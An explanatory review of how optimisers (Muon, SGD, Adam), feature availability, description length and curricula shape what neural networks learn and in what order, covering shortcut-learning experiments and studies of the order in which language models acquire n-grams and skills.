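In the two-layer linear network, simplified Muon makes both weights of an unfinished pattern grow at a constant rate. Starting from zero, p = q = t in suitable units of time, so the pattern's strength is a = t² until it reaches s at t = √s. The two patterns in the earlier example have equal strength until t = 1, when the weak one is complete, and the strong one is complete at t = 1.73. When the strong pattern is half learned, the weak one is already finished, whereas under gradient descent it has reached 1.4 per cent of its final strength. The units of time differ between the two methods, so only the order of learning is comparable. Dragutinović and colleagues largely credit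 this result to earlier work by Bhavya Vasudeva and colleagues.

The plateaus disappear because the size of Muon's steps does not shrink with the gradient. But simplified Muon also turns tiny leftover errors into full-sized steps, so the strength of a learned pattern oscillates around its correct value. The loss of order also occurs in simplified attention. In a simulation with 20 heads and a task that needed two, gradient descent activated only two heads, while Muon activated all 20.

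Adam may behave similarly, because it divides each weight's step by the typical size of that weight's recent gradients. An extreme simplification of Adam moves every weight by the same amount, however large or small its gradient. In a linear network whose layers are diagonal matrices, this version follows the same path as simplified Muon. Nobody has derived an equivalent result for full Adam in ordinary networks.

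Rare patterns are among the weak ones, so the choice of optimiser also affects how much frequency matters. Dragutinović and colleagues cite two studies from 2026 in which networks trained with Muon learned more evenly from unbalanced data than networks trained with other optimisers. Frequency alone therefore cannot determine the order of learning, even when the data stay the same.

### Digits, pixels and brightness

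To see whether the optimiser changes which feature a network relies on, Dragutinović and colleagues put two features into each training image. One was a handwritten digit from MNIST. The other was a single bright pixel whose position also identified the digit, so that either feature was enough to predict the label. They trained the same small convolutional network with SGD and with full Muon, and tested it on two special sets of images:

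- Images with the digit but no added pixel.
- Images in which the pixel indicated a different digit from the one shown, so that the answer revealed which feature the network followed.

The network trained with SGD relied on the digit alone for much longer than the network trained with Muon, which was already using the pixel noticeably when its accuracy on digit-only images peaked. By the end of training, when the digit and the pixel conflicted, the SGD network followed the digit more often and the Muon network followed the pixel more often. Running SGD for 100 epochs instead of 10 did not change its preference. Both features were still present in the last hidden layer of both networks, so the optimisers differed in how much weight each feature received.

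When the pixel was faint, SGD reached a higher peak accuracy than Muon on digit-only images, but as the pixel became brighter, Muon came to do better. This fits the linear theory if the digit is the stronger feature when the pixel is faint and the weaker one when the pixel is bright, because SGD concentrates on the stronger feature while Muon learns both. The same reversal appeared on images with conflicting features when only 90 or 95 per cent of the training images contained the pixel.

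The comparison of peak accuracies favours a developer who knows what to look for, because finding the peak requires a set of digit-only images. A developer who suspected nothing and used ordinary held-out data would not know when to stop training.

In an earlier comparison of Adam and SGD, *The Rich and the Simple* (2025), Vasudeva and colleagues argued that SGD's simplicity bias makes it rely more than Adam on spurious features, which predict the label in training but not elsewhere. In the digit-and-pixel experiment, however, Adam sometimes did worse than SGD, and which optimiser did better again depended on brightness. The two findings are compatible if the spurious features in the earlier work were the dominant ones, though the difference could also come from other details of the tasks.

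Some learning biases may be too strong for a change of optimiser to matter. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020), Harshay Shah and colleagues found that, with every optimiser they tried, networks used only the simplest of several fully predictive features.

### Generalising to unseen combinations

A second experiment by Dragutinović and colleagues tests more cleanly whether the optimiser selects among rules that fit the same data. The network had seven input sources and seven output destinations, a toy version of a model that handles text, images and sound. Each source had its own code for the numbers 1 to 4, and the network had to produce the output vector for the number it was given. Each source had its own encoder and each destination its own decoder, but all signals passed through one shared hidden layer. The network had no activation functions.

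The training data paired each source with only two of the seven destinations, leaving 35 of the 49 pairings unseen. A network could fit the data by learning one common representation of the numbers or by memorising each of the 14 training pairings separately, but only the common representation would work on the unseen pairings.

The networks trained with SGD and with simplified Muon both fitted the training data perfectly, but only the one trained with SGD gave the right outputs for the unseen pairings. Its shared layer had a rank of about 4, which matches the four numbers. The shared layer trained with simplified Muon had a much higher effective rank.

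The explanation builds on work that Andrew Saxe and colleagues published in 2022. A route through the network that many pairings share receives gradient from all of them, so under gradient descent it grows much faster than a route that serves a single pairing. The shared route reduces the error before the single-pairing routes have grown. Simplified Muon removes this advantage by making all routes grow at the same speed, and the outcome then depends on other conditions, such as the starting weights.

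A third experiment used full Muon and a two-layer transformer. The training sequences moved around a circle of eight numbers in steps of a fixed size. For example, a step of 3 gives 1, 4, 7, 2, 5, 8, 3, 6 and then starts again. The transformer was trained on steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3, then tested on continuing sequences with a step of −2. With SGD, it learned the missing step nearly as well as the step of 2. With Muon it did poorly, and with Adam it also seemed to miss the common structure. The contrast between SGD and Muon persisted with three or four attention heads per layer, and when the missing step was −1.

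But SGD failed to learn the missing step when the researchers used the standard loss for language models instead of squared error. It also failed when they added layer normalisation or fully connected layers, or lowered the rank of the attention heads. Practical language models use the standard loss, layer normalisation and fully connected layers, so the result does not show that SGD would find shared rules in a standard transformer.

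Introducing the step sizes one after another did not help Muon, but another test supports the idea that gradual learning was the cause. When the researchers switched on the transformer's weights gradually, one head at a time, a variant of Adam learned the missing step much better than before. The benefit varied greatly with the learning rate, so this evidence is only suggestive.

All these experiments used networks small enough to train in minutes on one graphics processor, and the proofs assume extremely small starting weights that line up with the patterns in the data. Large models are difficult to train with SGD because training becomes unstable. Dragutinović and colleagues cite one result from a larger model. Yuxing Liu and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-2 memorised more when trained and fine-tuned with Muon than with Adam or SGD.

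## Which feature wins when several predict the label

In the digit-and-pixel experiment, either feature was enough to predict the label, and the optimiser influenced which one the network used. Ordinary datasets contain the same ambiguity. Photographs of cows usually show grass, so a network can label them correctly from either the cow or the grass. The grass is a shortcut, an easily learned feature that predicts the label in training but fails when conditions change, for example when a cow stands on a beach. Held-out photographs also show cows on grass, so testing on them cannot reveal which feature the network uses.

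### Digits joined to photographs

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Harshay Shah and colleagues gave the first strong demonstration that a network can completely ignore a useful feature. Each of their images joined an MNIST digit to a CIFAR-10 photograph. Images in one class paired a 0 with a car, and those in the other paired a 1 with a truck, so either the digit or the photograph was enough to identify the class.

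A randomisation test shows which half a trained network uses. The experimenter replaces the digit in each test image with one from another randomly chosen test image, and keeps the photograph and the label. The digit then matches the label only half the time, while the photograph still always matches. A network that uses only the digit drops to 50 per cent accuracy, and a network that uses only the photograph keeps its score. The experimenter then repeats the test, replacing the photographs instead. Each half still looks normal on its own, so strange-looking digits or photographs cannot explain a drop in accuracy.

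Shah and colleagues tested four standard image networks. Replacing the digits with random ones reduced all four to about chance accuracy. Replacing the photographs with random ones changed neither the networks' answers nor the distribution of their output scores. Yet one of the networks reached 95.4 per cent accuracy when trained on the photographs alone, so it could learn the feature it had ignored. *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026) repeated the test and reported 48.05 per cent accuracy with random digits and 99.85 per cent with random photographs.

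For synthetic data, Shah and colleagues measured a feature's complexity by the number of linear pieces that the best decision boundary needs. In their simplest example, the label y is +1 or −1, and the first feature equals y, so one threshold separates the classes. The second feature is 0 when y = −1, and +1 or −1 at random when y = +1, so it needs two thresholds. Early in training, gradient descent changes a feature's weight at a rate roughly proportional to the average of the label times the feature. This product is always 1 for the first feature but averages 0 for the second, so the first weight grows steadily while the second hardly moves. The classes differ in the mean of the first feature but only in the variance of the second, so this is another case of a network learning means before covariances. Shah and colleagues proved that a network with one hidden layer reaches almost perfect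 test accuracy in this setting while its weights for the second feature stay close to their small starting values.

Once the network has learned the first feature, it learns the second more slowly. If the network gives the correct label probability p, the gradient of the standard loss −log p at the network's output has size 1 − p. At p = 0.99 the gradient is a fiftieth of its size at p = 0.5, so examples that the network already classifies confidently from the digit teach it little about the photograph. Mohammad Pezeshki and colleagues analysed this effect, called gradient starvation, in 2021.

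The preference for simple features can also lower accuracy on ordinary held-out data. In another synthetic dataset, the simple feature alone could predict at most 95 per cent of labels correctly, while any one of 49 complex features could predict them all. Networks trained on 40,000 examples without the simple feature learned the complex features and made no test errors. When the simple feature was present, the networks relied on it alone and scored about 95 per cent on the test data. They still fitted at least 98 per cent of the training examples, presumably by memorising many of those that the simple feature misclassified.

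### Recovering the ignored photograph

Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, got a network to use the photograph while the digit was still in the image. The method trains a small fully connected network many times on the same data. The first round is ordinary training. After each round, a singular value decomposition finds the three strongest input directions of every weight matrix, and a matrix V collects them. The next round starts from fresh weights and replaces each gradient G with

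G(I − VVᵀ),

which removes the part of the gradient that lies along the collected directions. The method applies the same projection to the weights, so each new network has to find other directions.

To see which half of an image a network followed, Yunis swapped halves between the classes. A network that used only the digit would get every image wrong after a digit swap. In the early rounds, swapping the digits produced errors on nearly every image, while swapping the photographs made no difference. In later rounds, swapping the photographs produced errors on more than 60 per cent of images, and swapping the digits on fewer than half.

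This result is consistent with the 2020 finding, because networks still ignored the photograph under ordinary training. They also ignored it when trained with Muon, even though Muon had shifted networks towards the pixel in the digit-and-pixel study. But the result changes the explanation. The architecture and the data allow a network to use the photograph while the digit is present, so the neglect comes from ordinary training, and a method given no information about which half matters can reverse it. By the later rounds, however, the blocked directions had destroyed most of the digit's signal inside the network, which makes the experiment similar to removing the digit. The method also did little for larger image classifiers. On a transfer test, groups of networks trained this way scored 30.4 per cent, compared with 29.8 per cent for groups that differed only in their random starting weights.

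A network that ignores a feature in its answers may still represent it internally. Retraining only the last layer, a popular remedy, works only if the earlier layers still carry the neglected feature. In the digit-and-pixel study, both features were present in the last hidden layer. Yunis trained a linear classifier to tell cars from trucks using the middle layers of five networks, and it reached 65 per cent accuracy with early-round networks and 69 per cent with late-round ones. The early figure suggests that some information about the photograph survived ordinary training, although Yunis warns that the classifier was large enough to inflate both numbers. In the theoretical model of *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026), the true rule is "exactly one input is 1" and a shortcut is also available. The shortcut eventually suppresses the true feature,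 so last-layer retraining may work for some pairs of features and not for others.

### Predictivity and availability

The digit and the photograph were equally predictive, so something else determined which one the network used. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a feature's predictivity, the probability that it indicates the correct label, from its availability, how easily a network can extract it from the input.

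They generated data in which each property has its own control. Every example starts from two numbers, a core feature z_c and a shortcut z_s, whose signs indicate the label. The input is

x = α_c z_c w_c + α_s z_s w_s,

where w_c and w_s are random directions in a space of 100 dimensions. Raising α_s makes the shortcut more prominent but leaves its sign, and therefore its predictivity, unchanged. Because each feature adds some information, even the best possible classifier uses the shortcut a little. Hermann and colleagues therefore defined shortcut bias as a network's reliance on the shortcut beyond that of the best classifier.

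When both features were 90 per cent predictive, networks preferred the more available one. When the shortcut was amplified enough, they preferred it even if it was less predictive than the core feature. When the shortcut was 85 per cent predictive and 64 times as strong as the core feature, deeper networks were more biased towards it. Linear networks had little bias, and adding a single hidden layer of ReLU or tanh units increased it. Linear networks also learn strong patterns before weak ones, as the formulas of Saxe and colleagues show, but given enough time they learn the weak ones too.

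A theoretical analysis of very wide two-layer networks agrees with these results. Linear networks show no availability bias, while ReLU networks are more sensitive to the feature with the larger product αμ, where α is the feature's availability and μ is its predictivity, measured as the distance in standard deviations between a class's mean and the boundary. Predictivities of 90 and 85 per cent correspond to μ = 1.28 and μ = 1.04, so a ReLU network should be more sensitive to the less predictive feature once that feature is about 1.24 times as available as the other. The derivation uses a quadratic approximation to the exact kernel, and it predicts the direction of the bias but not its size.

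In images, the area a feature covers affects its availability. Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square whose colours each indicated the label, and a standard image network relied more on the larger shape's colour even when it was less predictive. They also trained networks to tell water birds from land birds in images where the background usually matched the bird. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on birds with mismatched backgrounds fell much further than it would for the best classifier. Shrinking the background or removing its colour raised that accuracy.

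Availability and predictivity are harder to separate outside synthetic data. In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026), the measured availability of a shortcut rose with its correlation with the true label. Availability measured from a network may therefore partly reflect predictivity.

### Coarse cues in texture images

*Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (Şirin, Hou and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar conflict in real images that differ mainly in texture, including tissue slides, fabrics and ground surfaces. The researchers split each image into frequency components. The lowest components carry shading and other gradual changes, and higher ones carry finer detail. They removed one component at a time from the test images and measured how much accuracy fell. The lowest component alone accounted for 28 per cent of the accuracy on ground surfaces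 and 24 per cent on tissue slides.

Next, they removed several of the lowest components from both the training and the test images and trained new networks. Accuracy rose by up to 10 per cent on ordinary held-out images and by up to 40 per cent on images with artificial fog. For tissue slides, held-out accuracy rose from 84 to 88 per cent. The finer detail therefore predicted the label better, but networks that could use the coarse cues relied mostly on those. Removing shading also removes irrelevant variation between images, which could explain the gain in accuracy, but the component-by-component test makes a shortcut the more likely explanation.

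The effect depends on the dataset. CIFAR-10 accuracy rose by only 0.6 per cent when the lowest-frequency components were missing. On galaxy and satellite images, held-out accuracy fell by about 1 per cent, but accuracy on corrupted images rose by 3 to 7 per cent. On some tasks, therefore, low-frequency cues carry information that the network needs and are not merely shortcuts.

### A price in bits for each rule

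Marty and colleagues combine the cost of learning a rule with its predictive power. They treat a network as if it chose the rule p that minimises

L(p) + N · D(p).

The sum is a description length, as defined earlier, for N training examples. L(p) is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, and D(p) is how many more bits per label the rule needs than the best possible predictions from the whole input. The sum includes L(p) once and D(p) for every example, so the winning rule is one with a short description when data are scarce and an accurate one when data are plentiful.

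Take three invented rules for classifying birds:

- A shortcut based on the background costs 100 bits and has an excess of 0.2 bits per label.
- A robust rule based on the bird's shape costs 1,100 bits and has an excess of 0.01.
- An environment-specific rule first works out where the photograph comes from and then applies the habits of that place. It costs 11,100 bits and has no excess.

The total costs in bits are:

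| Training examples | Shortcut | Robust rule | Environment-specific rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | **300** | 1,110 | 11,100 |
| 10,000 | 2,100 | **1,200** | 11,100 |
| 100,000 | 20,100 | **2,100** | 11,100 |
| 2,000,000 | 400,100 | 21,100 | **11,100** |

Two rules tie when the number of examples, N, equals the difference in their fixed bits divided by the difference in their excess bits per example. The robust rule overtakes the shortcut at about 5,263 examples (1,000/0.19), and the environment-specific rule overtakes the robust one at 1,000,000 examples (10,000/0.01).

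The robust rule may not win at any dataset size. If its excess were 0.19 bits instead of 0.01, it would need 100,000 examples to overtake the shortcut. But the environment-specific rule would overtake the shortcut at 55,000, so the learner would switch from the shortcut directly to the environment-specific rule, which is also fragile.

For the digits joined to photographs, both rules predict the label perfectly and have no excess bits, so N drops out of the comparison and the rule that takes fewer bits to learn wins, however much data of the same kind the developer adds. The synthetic dataset with the 95 per cent feature is a harder test, because the simple feature gives no information about a tenth of the examples. This adds 0.1 excess bits per label, or 4,000 bits over 40,000 examples. The compression account therefore fits the result only if a complex feature takes at least 4,000 more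 bits to learn than the simple one. That is possible, but Shah and colleagues did not measure how many bits each feature takes to learn.

### Testing the predicted switches

Marty and colleagues tested the account on a version of Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which colour also predicts the label. The task was to classify each digit as below 5 or at least 5. Each image came from one of two environments, which paired red and green with the labels in opposite ways.

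In the first scenario, three quarters of the images came from one environment, so colour alone gave the right label 75 per cent of the time. The digit always gave the right label but was harder to learn. Predicting from colour therefore took about 0.81 more bits per label than predicting from the digit.

In the second scenario, the environments were equally common, so colour alone was useless. The researchers also flipped 15 per cent of the labels before choosing the colours, which limited a digit-based rule to 85 per cent accuracy and left it with an excess of about 0.61 bits. A watermark, a column of black and white pixels at the edge of each image, identified the environment. The watermark and the colour together gave the label exactly, but a network had to memorise 100 random patterns to use them.

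They predicted the switches from each feature's prequential cost, measured with the other features randomised. To observe the switches, they trained networks on datasets of many sizes, then shuffled one feature at a time across the test images and measured how far accuracy fell. In the first scenario, networks relied on colour when they had few examples and on the digit when they had many. In the second, they relied on the digit at intermediate dataset sizes and on the watermark at larger ones. As predicted, networks switched from colour to the digit with fewer examples when colour was less reliable, and from the digit to the watermark with more examples when there were more watermark patterns. The correlation of 0.976 mentioned earlier covers all these configurations.

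The agreement is good evidence for the trade-off, at least in small fully connected networks on a task with neatly separated features. However, the account predicts that a learner drops one feature as soon as another offers a better overall trade-off. The networks instead shifted gradually and used both features for a while, so a network can evidently mix rules that the account treats as alternatives.

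### When more data favours a fragile cue

A larger dataset reduces the network's reliance on shortcuts in the first scenario, as developers often hope, but not in the second, where reliance on the digit peaked at an intermediate dataset size and then fell. Likewise, in the bird example, going from 100,000 to 2,000,000 photographs moves the learner from the robust rule to one that fails in any new place. Ordinary held-out accuracy would improve during the switch, because the environment-specific rule predicts better for the places in the dataset, so a developer who watched only that score would see no warning.

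On the compression account, both outcomes follow from the same trade-off between simplicity and accuracy. With more data, a model stops relying on a fragile cue that is simple but inaccurate, and starts relying on one that is complex but accurate. Marty and colleagues point out that limiting the dataset can therefore act as regularisation, because it stops the model from learning the complex cue. This would be hard to apply. The developer would need to know how much data makes the model switch to that cue, and estimating this requires a list of the competing features and a way to isolate each one.

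Changing the mix of the data may be more useful than limiting its size. Adding photographs from the same places only increases the dataset size N. Photographs from new places, where the old regularities fail, raise the excess loss of the environment-specific rule. If that loss rose above the robust rule's, the environment-specific rule would be both longer and less accurate, so the robust rule would win at every dataset size. A still longer rule that also covered the new places could eventually replace the robust one, but it would need more data to make up for its extra length.

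## The order in which language models learn, and attempts to change it

Developers usually shuffle pretraining text, so easy and hard passages reach the model in random order. Different language models still learn many regularities in a similar order. Researchers trace that order with checkpoints, copies of a model's weights saved at intervals during training.

### From single words to longer sequences

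The simplest way to predict the next word is to ignore the context and go by how common each word is overall. A bigram prediction uses only the previous word, and an n-gram prediction uses the previous n − 1 words. After "she put the kettle", the most likely next word is "the" going by overall frequency, but "on" going by a 5-gram prediction, which uses all four words.

Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, compared predictions based on word and n-gram frequencies with those of 1,418 checkpoints, from models with 14 million to 12 billion weights, on sentences that did not occur in the training data. The models' predictions were closest to single-word frequencies first, then to bigrams, then to longer and longer sequences of up to five words. As the predictions moved towards longer sequences, they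 moved away from shorter ones, and those of larger models moved further. Single-word frequency, n-gram probability and similarity of meaning between a word and its context together explained up to 98 per cent of the variation in the models' word probabilities.

The architecture made little difference to this order. Michaelov and colleagues trained transformers and two designs that keep a running state, Mamba and RWKV, on the same text in the same sequence. From step 80 onwards, the three designs' predictions had a correlation of at least 0.93. This is compatible with the experiments in which architecture decided which grammatical rule a network learned, because two models can agree on almost every ordinary word and still differ on the rare sentences that distinguish two rules.

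The order resembles the one in image classifiers, which learn means before covariances. Chang and Bergen (2025) found in *Bigram Subnetworks* that a model that has learned to use more context still contains weights that can reproduce bigram predictions. They froze a model's weights, left the layers that encode and decode tokens intact, and searched the other layers for a small subset of weights that would reproduce bigram predictions with the rest set to zero. In a model with about a billion weights, the predictions made with 0.17 per cent of the weights in those other layers had a correlation of 0.959 with true bigram predictions.

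The best such subset appeared at around step 4,000, more than 2,000 steps after the whole model's predictions had been closest to bigrams. When a model "learns" bigrams therefore depends on whether one examines its outputs or its weights. Removing the subset from a fully trained model badly damaged its predictions, so later learning had evidently built on it. The search also found less accurate bigram subsets in networks with random weights, which suggests that part of the match comes from the search itself.

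### An order among skills

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, looked for a similar order in skills. Their implicit curriculum hypothesis is that models pretrained on shuffled text acquire skills in a stable order, with combinations after their parts. Of their 91 tasks, 53 are simple, such as copying a string, forming a plural or translating a word. The other 38 chain simple tasks together. For example, turning "run" into "RUNNING" requires forming "running" and then capitalising it.

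The study tests nine models from four families, with 410 million to 13 billion weights, at about 20 checkpoints each over up to the first trillion tokens of training. A task "emerges" at the first checkpoint where accuracy passes a threshold. Copying and simple questions about what a pronoun refers to emerged early, followed by changes of case, word forms such as plurals, translation, and finally many harder tasks.

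To compare two models, Liu and colleagues used a rank correlation, which is 1 if the tasks emerge in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. With a threshold of 80 per cent accuracy, the mean was 0.81 and the range 0.64 to 0.93. (That calculation covers 45 pairs, because it adds a tenth model.) The agreement depends heavily on the threshold, as the figures for the 36 pairs of nine models show:

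| Definition of emergence | Mean | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% accuracy | 0.860 | 0.597 | 0.955 |
| 80% accuracy at three checkpoints in a row | 0.790 | 0.599 | 0.961 |
| 50% of the model's own best accuracy | 0.528 | 0.085 | 0.866 |
| 80% of the model's own best accuracy | 0.500 | 0.077 | 0.773 |

Liu and colleagues suspect that relative thresholds mislead, because a weak model can reach half of its best score without being able to do the task. The objection is fair, but fixed thresholds can mislead too. Suppose a model's accuracy on copying and translation rises at the same pace, towards final values of 99 and 81 per cent. Translation will pass 80 per cent much later, although the model learned both in parallel. Some of the agreement may therefore reflect which tasks stay hard for every model rather than the order in which the models learn them. Tasks that a model never masters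 also share last place in its ranking, which can raise the correlation further.

In 54 of 76 comparisons, the composite task emerged no earlier than its parts. Some of this would happen even if combining the steps required no further learning. If a model gets each of two steps right 85 per cent of the time and the errors are independent, it gets both right 72 per cent of the time, so the composite passes an 80 per cent threshold later. In 19 comparisons the composite came before one of its parts, and in three it came before both. All three involved giving a first letter. The simple version of that task uses whole sentences and the composite versions use single words, so the simple version may have been harder.

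The models' internal activity also carried information about the order. For each task, Liu and colleagues averaged a model's activations on the prompts it answered correctly into a single vector. They then predicted the learning curve of each composite task from tasks with similar vectors. The predictions explained 68 to 84 per cent of the variation, depending on the model. Using only simple tasks for the prediction raised the average error for every model, so composite tasks share something that their parts do not capture.

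### Frequency or simplicity?

Single words and word pairs are common as well as simple. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a position paper on the study of training, raises the possibility that networks have no preference for simplicity as such. Networks may instead favour whatever occurs disproportionately often, and simple patterns may be common because of nature or the way people collect data. The paper does not test this idea experimentally.

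It is hard to tell from the order in which models learn n-grams whether they prefer simplicity, because a sequence never occurs more often than the shorter sequences inside it. For example, every "at the end of the" contains an "end of". A learner that had to see each sequence a fixed number of times would learn the short ones before the longer ones that contain them, even with no preference for simplicity. The same problem probably affects composite tasks, since text that requires both translation and capital letters must be rarer than text that requires either one.

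An experimenter could separate the two explanations by planting artificial rules in the training text and setting each rule's frequency independently of its complexity. If a model needs m occurrences to learn a rule that appears r times per million tokens, it learns the rule after m/r million tokens. If only frequency matters, m is the same for all rules, so the model learns equally frequent rules at the same time, and swapping the frequencies of two rules that differ in frequency reverses the order in which it learns them. If simplicity matters, m is larger for complex rules. For example, if m is 100 for a simple rule and 10,000 for a complex one, the model would learn both at the same time only if the complex rule were 100 times as frequent.

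The experimenter has to choose the measure of complexity in advance, leave the remaining text unchanged, and make the two rules equally useful for prediction, so that each reduces the loss by the same amount per occurrence. An easier test could use ordinary text and compare very common five-word phrases with rare word pairs from elsewhere, because frequency would favor learning the phrases first, while length would favor the pairs.

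Small experiments already count against the strict frequency account. In the work on 40-bit strings, every training example followed the target rule, so the rules did not differ in frequency, yet networks learned some easily and others not at all. Angelica Chen and colleagues added a term to a language model's loss that changed when the model formed an internal representation of sentence structure. According to Biderman and colleagues, this confirmed that the representation caused a later jump in grammatical ability. Because the training text stayed the same, word frequencies cannot explain the change in timing. It is still unclear how much of the usual learning order comes from frequency, because the studies of shuffled pretraining used text in which frequency and simplicity vary together.

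### Why easy examples can make parity learnable

A curriculum is a deliberate order of training examples, usually from easy to hard. The theory is clearest for parity, which networks struggle to learn from random bits. Elisabetta Cornacchia and Elchanan Mossel proved in 2023 that a network can learn parities with much less computation if it first sees strings in which most bits have the same value.

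The reason takes only a few lines. With bits written as +1 and −1, let the target be x₁x₂x₃x₄ among 40 bits. If +1 and −1 are equally likely, the average of the target times any one bit is zero. If each bit is instead +1 nine times in ten, its average is 0.8, and

- for a relevant bit, E[x₁ · x₁x₂x₃x₄] = E[x₂x₃x₄] = 0.8³ ≈ 0.51;
- for an irrelevant bit, E[x₅ · x₁x₂x₃x₄] = 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33.

A thousand examples determine each average to within about 0.03, so the four relevant bits can be identified. The biased strings also provide intermediate steps that parity otherwise lacks. Writing xᵢ = 0.8 + zᵢ turns the target into (0.8 + z₁)(0.8 + z₂)(0.8 + z₃)(0.8 + z₄). The expanded product contains each z alone, every pair, every triple and the product of all four, so a network can add one variable at a time.

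Training on the biased strings alone could still leave a network with a poor rule for strings with many −1s, since it rarely sees any. In the second stage, the network trains on ordinary random strings, starting from weights that already favour the right bits.

This curriculum changes the examples as well as their order. Emmanuel Abbe, Cornacchia and Aryo Lotfi (2023) isolated the effect of order by using a fixed mixture of biased and ordinary strings. They proved that, under certain conditions, a two-layer network learns large parities if the biased strings come first, while networks trained on the shuffled mixture need more steps. Order here affects how fast the network learns and therefore, when the number of steps is limited, whether it learns the rule at all. But Cornacchia and Mossel also described functions for which a fixed number of such stages does not help.

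Easy examples can help even when they don't come first. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) describes a transformer that learned to follow chains of steps through reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. When tested only on the longest chains, it did better if its training data also included shorter ones. *Making Hard Problems Easier with Custom Data Distributions and Loss Regularization* (2024) reports that training on a mix of problem lengths made small transformers better at copying sequences and at retrieving the value that belongs to a key. Both results concern the mix of examples, so they do not support any particular order.

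### Sorting a fixed body of text

Pretraining usually goes through most of the text only once, so sorting the text determines when a model sees each passage. In *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, Elgaar and Amiri (2026) cut a large mixed collection of text into blocks of 2,048 tokens. They compared random order with three sorted orders of the same blocks, based on the age at which people typically learn the words in a block, the frequency of its words, and the variety of its verbs. Each run used 300 billion tokens. They trained models with 14 to 410 million weights on all four orders, and a model with a billion weights on only the random and verb-variety orders.

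To see whether the course of training changed, Elgaar and Amiri took 14 measurements of the weights at each checkpoint, such as their overall size, and fitted a hidden Markov model, a statistical method that divides a sequence into recurring states. When they used five states and runs of the smallest language model, training passed through the same phases under all four orders. The curricula changed only how long training stayed in each phase. But these phases describe the weights, and two models can go through the same phases while learning different rules of grammar.

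The final abilities of small models did differ. The verb order raised accuracy on one type of wh-question by about 9 percentage points on average, with the largest gains in models of up to 70 million weights and none at 410 million. The word-frequency order lowered accuracy on phrases such as "at most" and "at least" by about 14 points on average. Models of up to 160 million weights also deteriorated late in training when the order was random. Their loss began to rise again, and a few directions came to dominate the output layer. Models trained on the sorted orders largely avoided this. At 410 million and a billion weights the differences were small, so the study gives little reason to expect a lasting effect in large models.

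Direction also mattered, since most of the verb order's advantage in accuracy disappeared when Elgaar and Amiri reversed it in a small model. The advantage could come from starting with easy text, but it could also come from ending with text that has varied verbs, because models tend to reflect recent data more strongly. Sorting also rearranged the sources. The word-frequency order put computer code early, medical abstracts near the middle and general web text late, and its effects could come from that sequence of topics.

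### Separating order from selection

A curriculum can also help by keeping poor data out of the early part of training. A model that reaches its best score before training ends has seen only the easier data, and it may have scored well because the rest was left out. Zhang, Mohamed and colleagues (2025) tested this possibility in *Beyond Random Sampling* with more than 200 models, most of which had half a billion weights and trained on 10 billion tokens. Their measures of difficulty included how well a text compresses, how varied its vocabulary is, and how easy it is to read.

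For each of three curricula, a new model was trained on the data that the original model had seen before its best checkpoint, but in shuffled order. The new models beat those trained on a random sample but did worse than those trained on the same data in curriculum order. The benefit therefore came partly from the choice of data and partly from their order.

Much of the benefit was faster training. With the better curricula, models reached the baseline's performance in 18 to 45 per cent fewer steps, though the 45 per cent figure is for reaching 99.5 per cent of the baseline's best score. When Zhang and colleagues sorted a fixed dataset from easy to hard, the early advantage had mostly shrunk by the end of training. Sorting text by its difficulty for another language model gave good early results, but performance then dropped, perhaps because the text hardest for such a model is often just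 noisy.

A further experiment gives better evidence of a lasting effect. Zhang and colleagues trained one model on 10 billion tokens sorted by variety of vocabulary and another on the same tokens in random order. Both then continued on the same 10 billion new tokens, shuffled. The model that started on sorted text finished 2.6 per cent ahead on the average of eight benchmarks. When it continued instead from its best earlier checkpoint, and so skipped the hardest text, it led by 3.5 per cent. The 2.6 per cent lead is more informative because both models had seen the same data by the end. In a longer run of 100 billion tokens, starting with a curriculum still gave an improvement of about 3.1 per cent. We cannot tell from average benchmark scores whether the models had learned different rules or the same rules more reliably.

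### Sorting by influence

People and networks may disagree about which texts are easy. Schoenegger, Thoma and colleagues (2025), in *Influence-driven Curriculum Learning for Pre-training on Limited Data*, therefore let a network supply the ranking. They first trained a model in random order, then measured for each document z how closely its gradient pointed in the same direction as the gradients of the other documents z′:

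influence(z) = average over z′ of cos(∇ℓ(z), ∇ℓ(z′)),

where ℓ is the loss. Typical documents score high and unusual ones score low. They sorted three datasets of about 10 million words in various ways by this score and trained new models, usually with ten passes over the data.

The best influence-based curricula raised average accuracy by up to 12.42 percentage points for RoBERTa, which fills in hidden words, and by up to 4.62 points for Llama, which predicts the next token. These gains were present at the end of training, so the curricula affected more than the pace of early learning. But neither sorting direction was consistently better. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that the benefit may come from grouping similar documents in the same batch. If so, it would not support the idea that networks should start with easy text.

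The largest gains should also be treated with caution, because each combination of model, dataset and curriculum was run only once, and the best of many single runs will look better than it should. Two of the three Llama baselines ended with a higher loss on new text than they started with, so some curricula were compared with a weak baseline. Curricula that moved gradually through the data without returning to earlier parts did worse than those that covered all the data in every pass. With the worst of them, Llama models scored 3 to 5 points below those trained in random order.

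### Repeating examples

A developer with a fixed number of training steps can show a model many examples once or fewer examples several times. François Charton and Julia Kempe (2024) compared these choices on three mathematical problems, including greatest common divisors and modular multiplication. For the same number of steps, transformers trained on a smaller set of repeated examples outperformed those trained on a larger set of examples seen only once. Repeating a small, randomly chosen subset while drawing the other examples normally also helped, so the repeated examples did not need to be easier than the rest.

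Similarly, in Paren's parity experiments, training on 8,000 examples worked better than training on 80,000 for the same number of steps, but not when training on the larger set ran for ten times as many steps. Repetition may have made the rule quicker to learn without changing what the network could eventually learn. But the longer run also repeated each example more often, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the extra steps or the extra repetitions made the difference.

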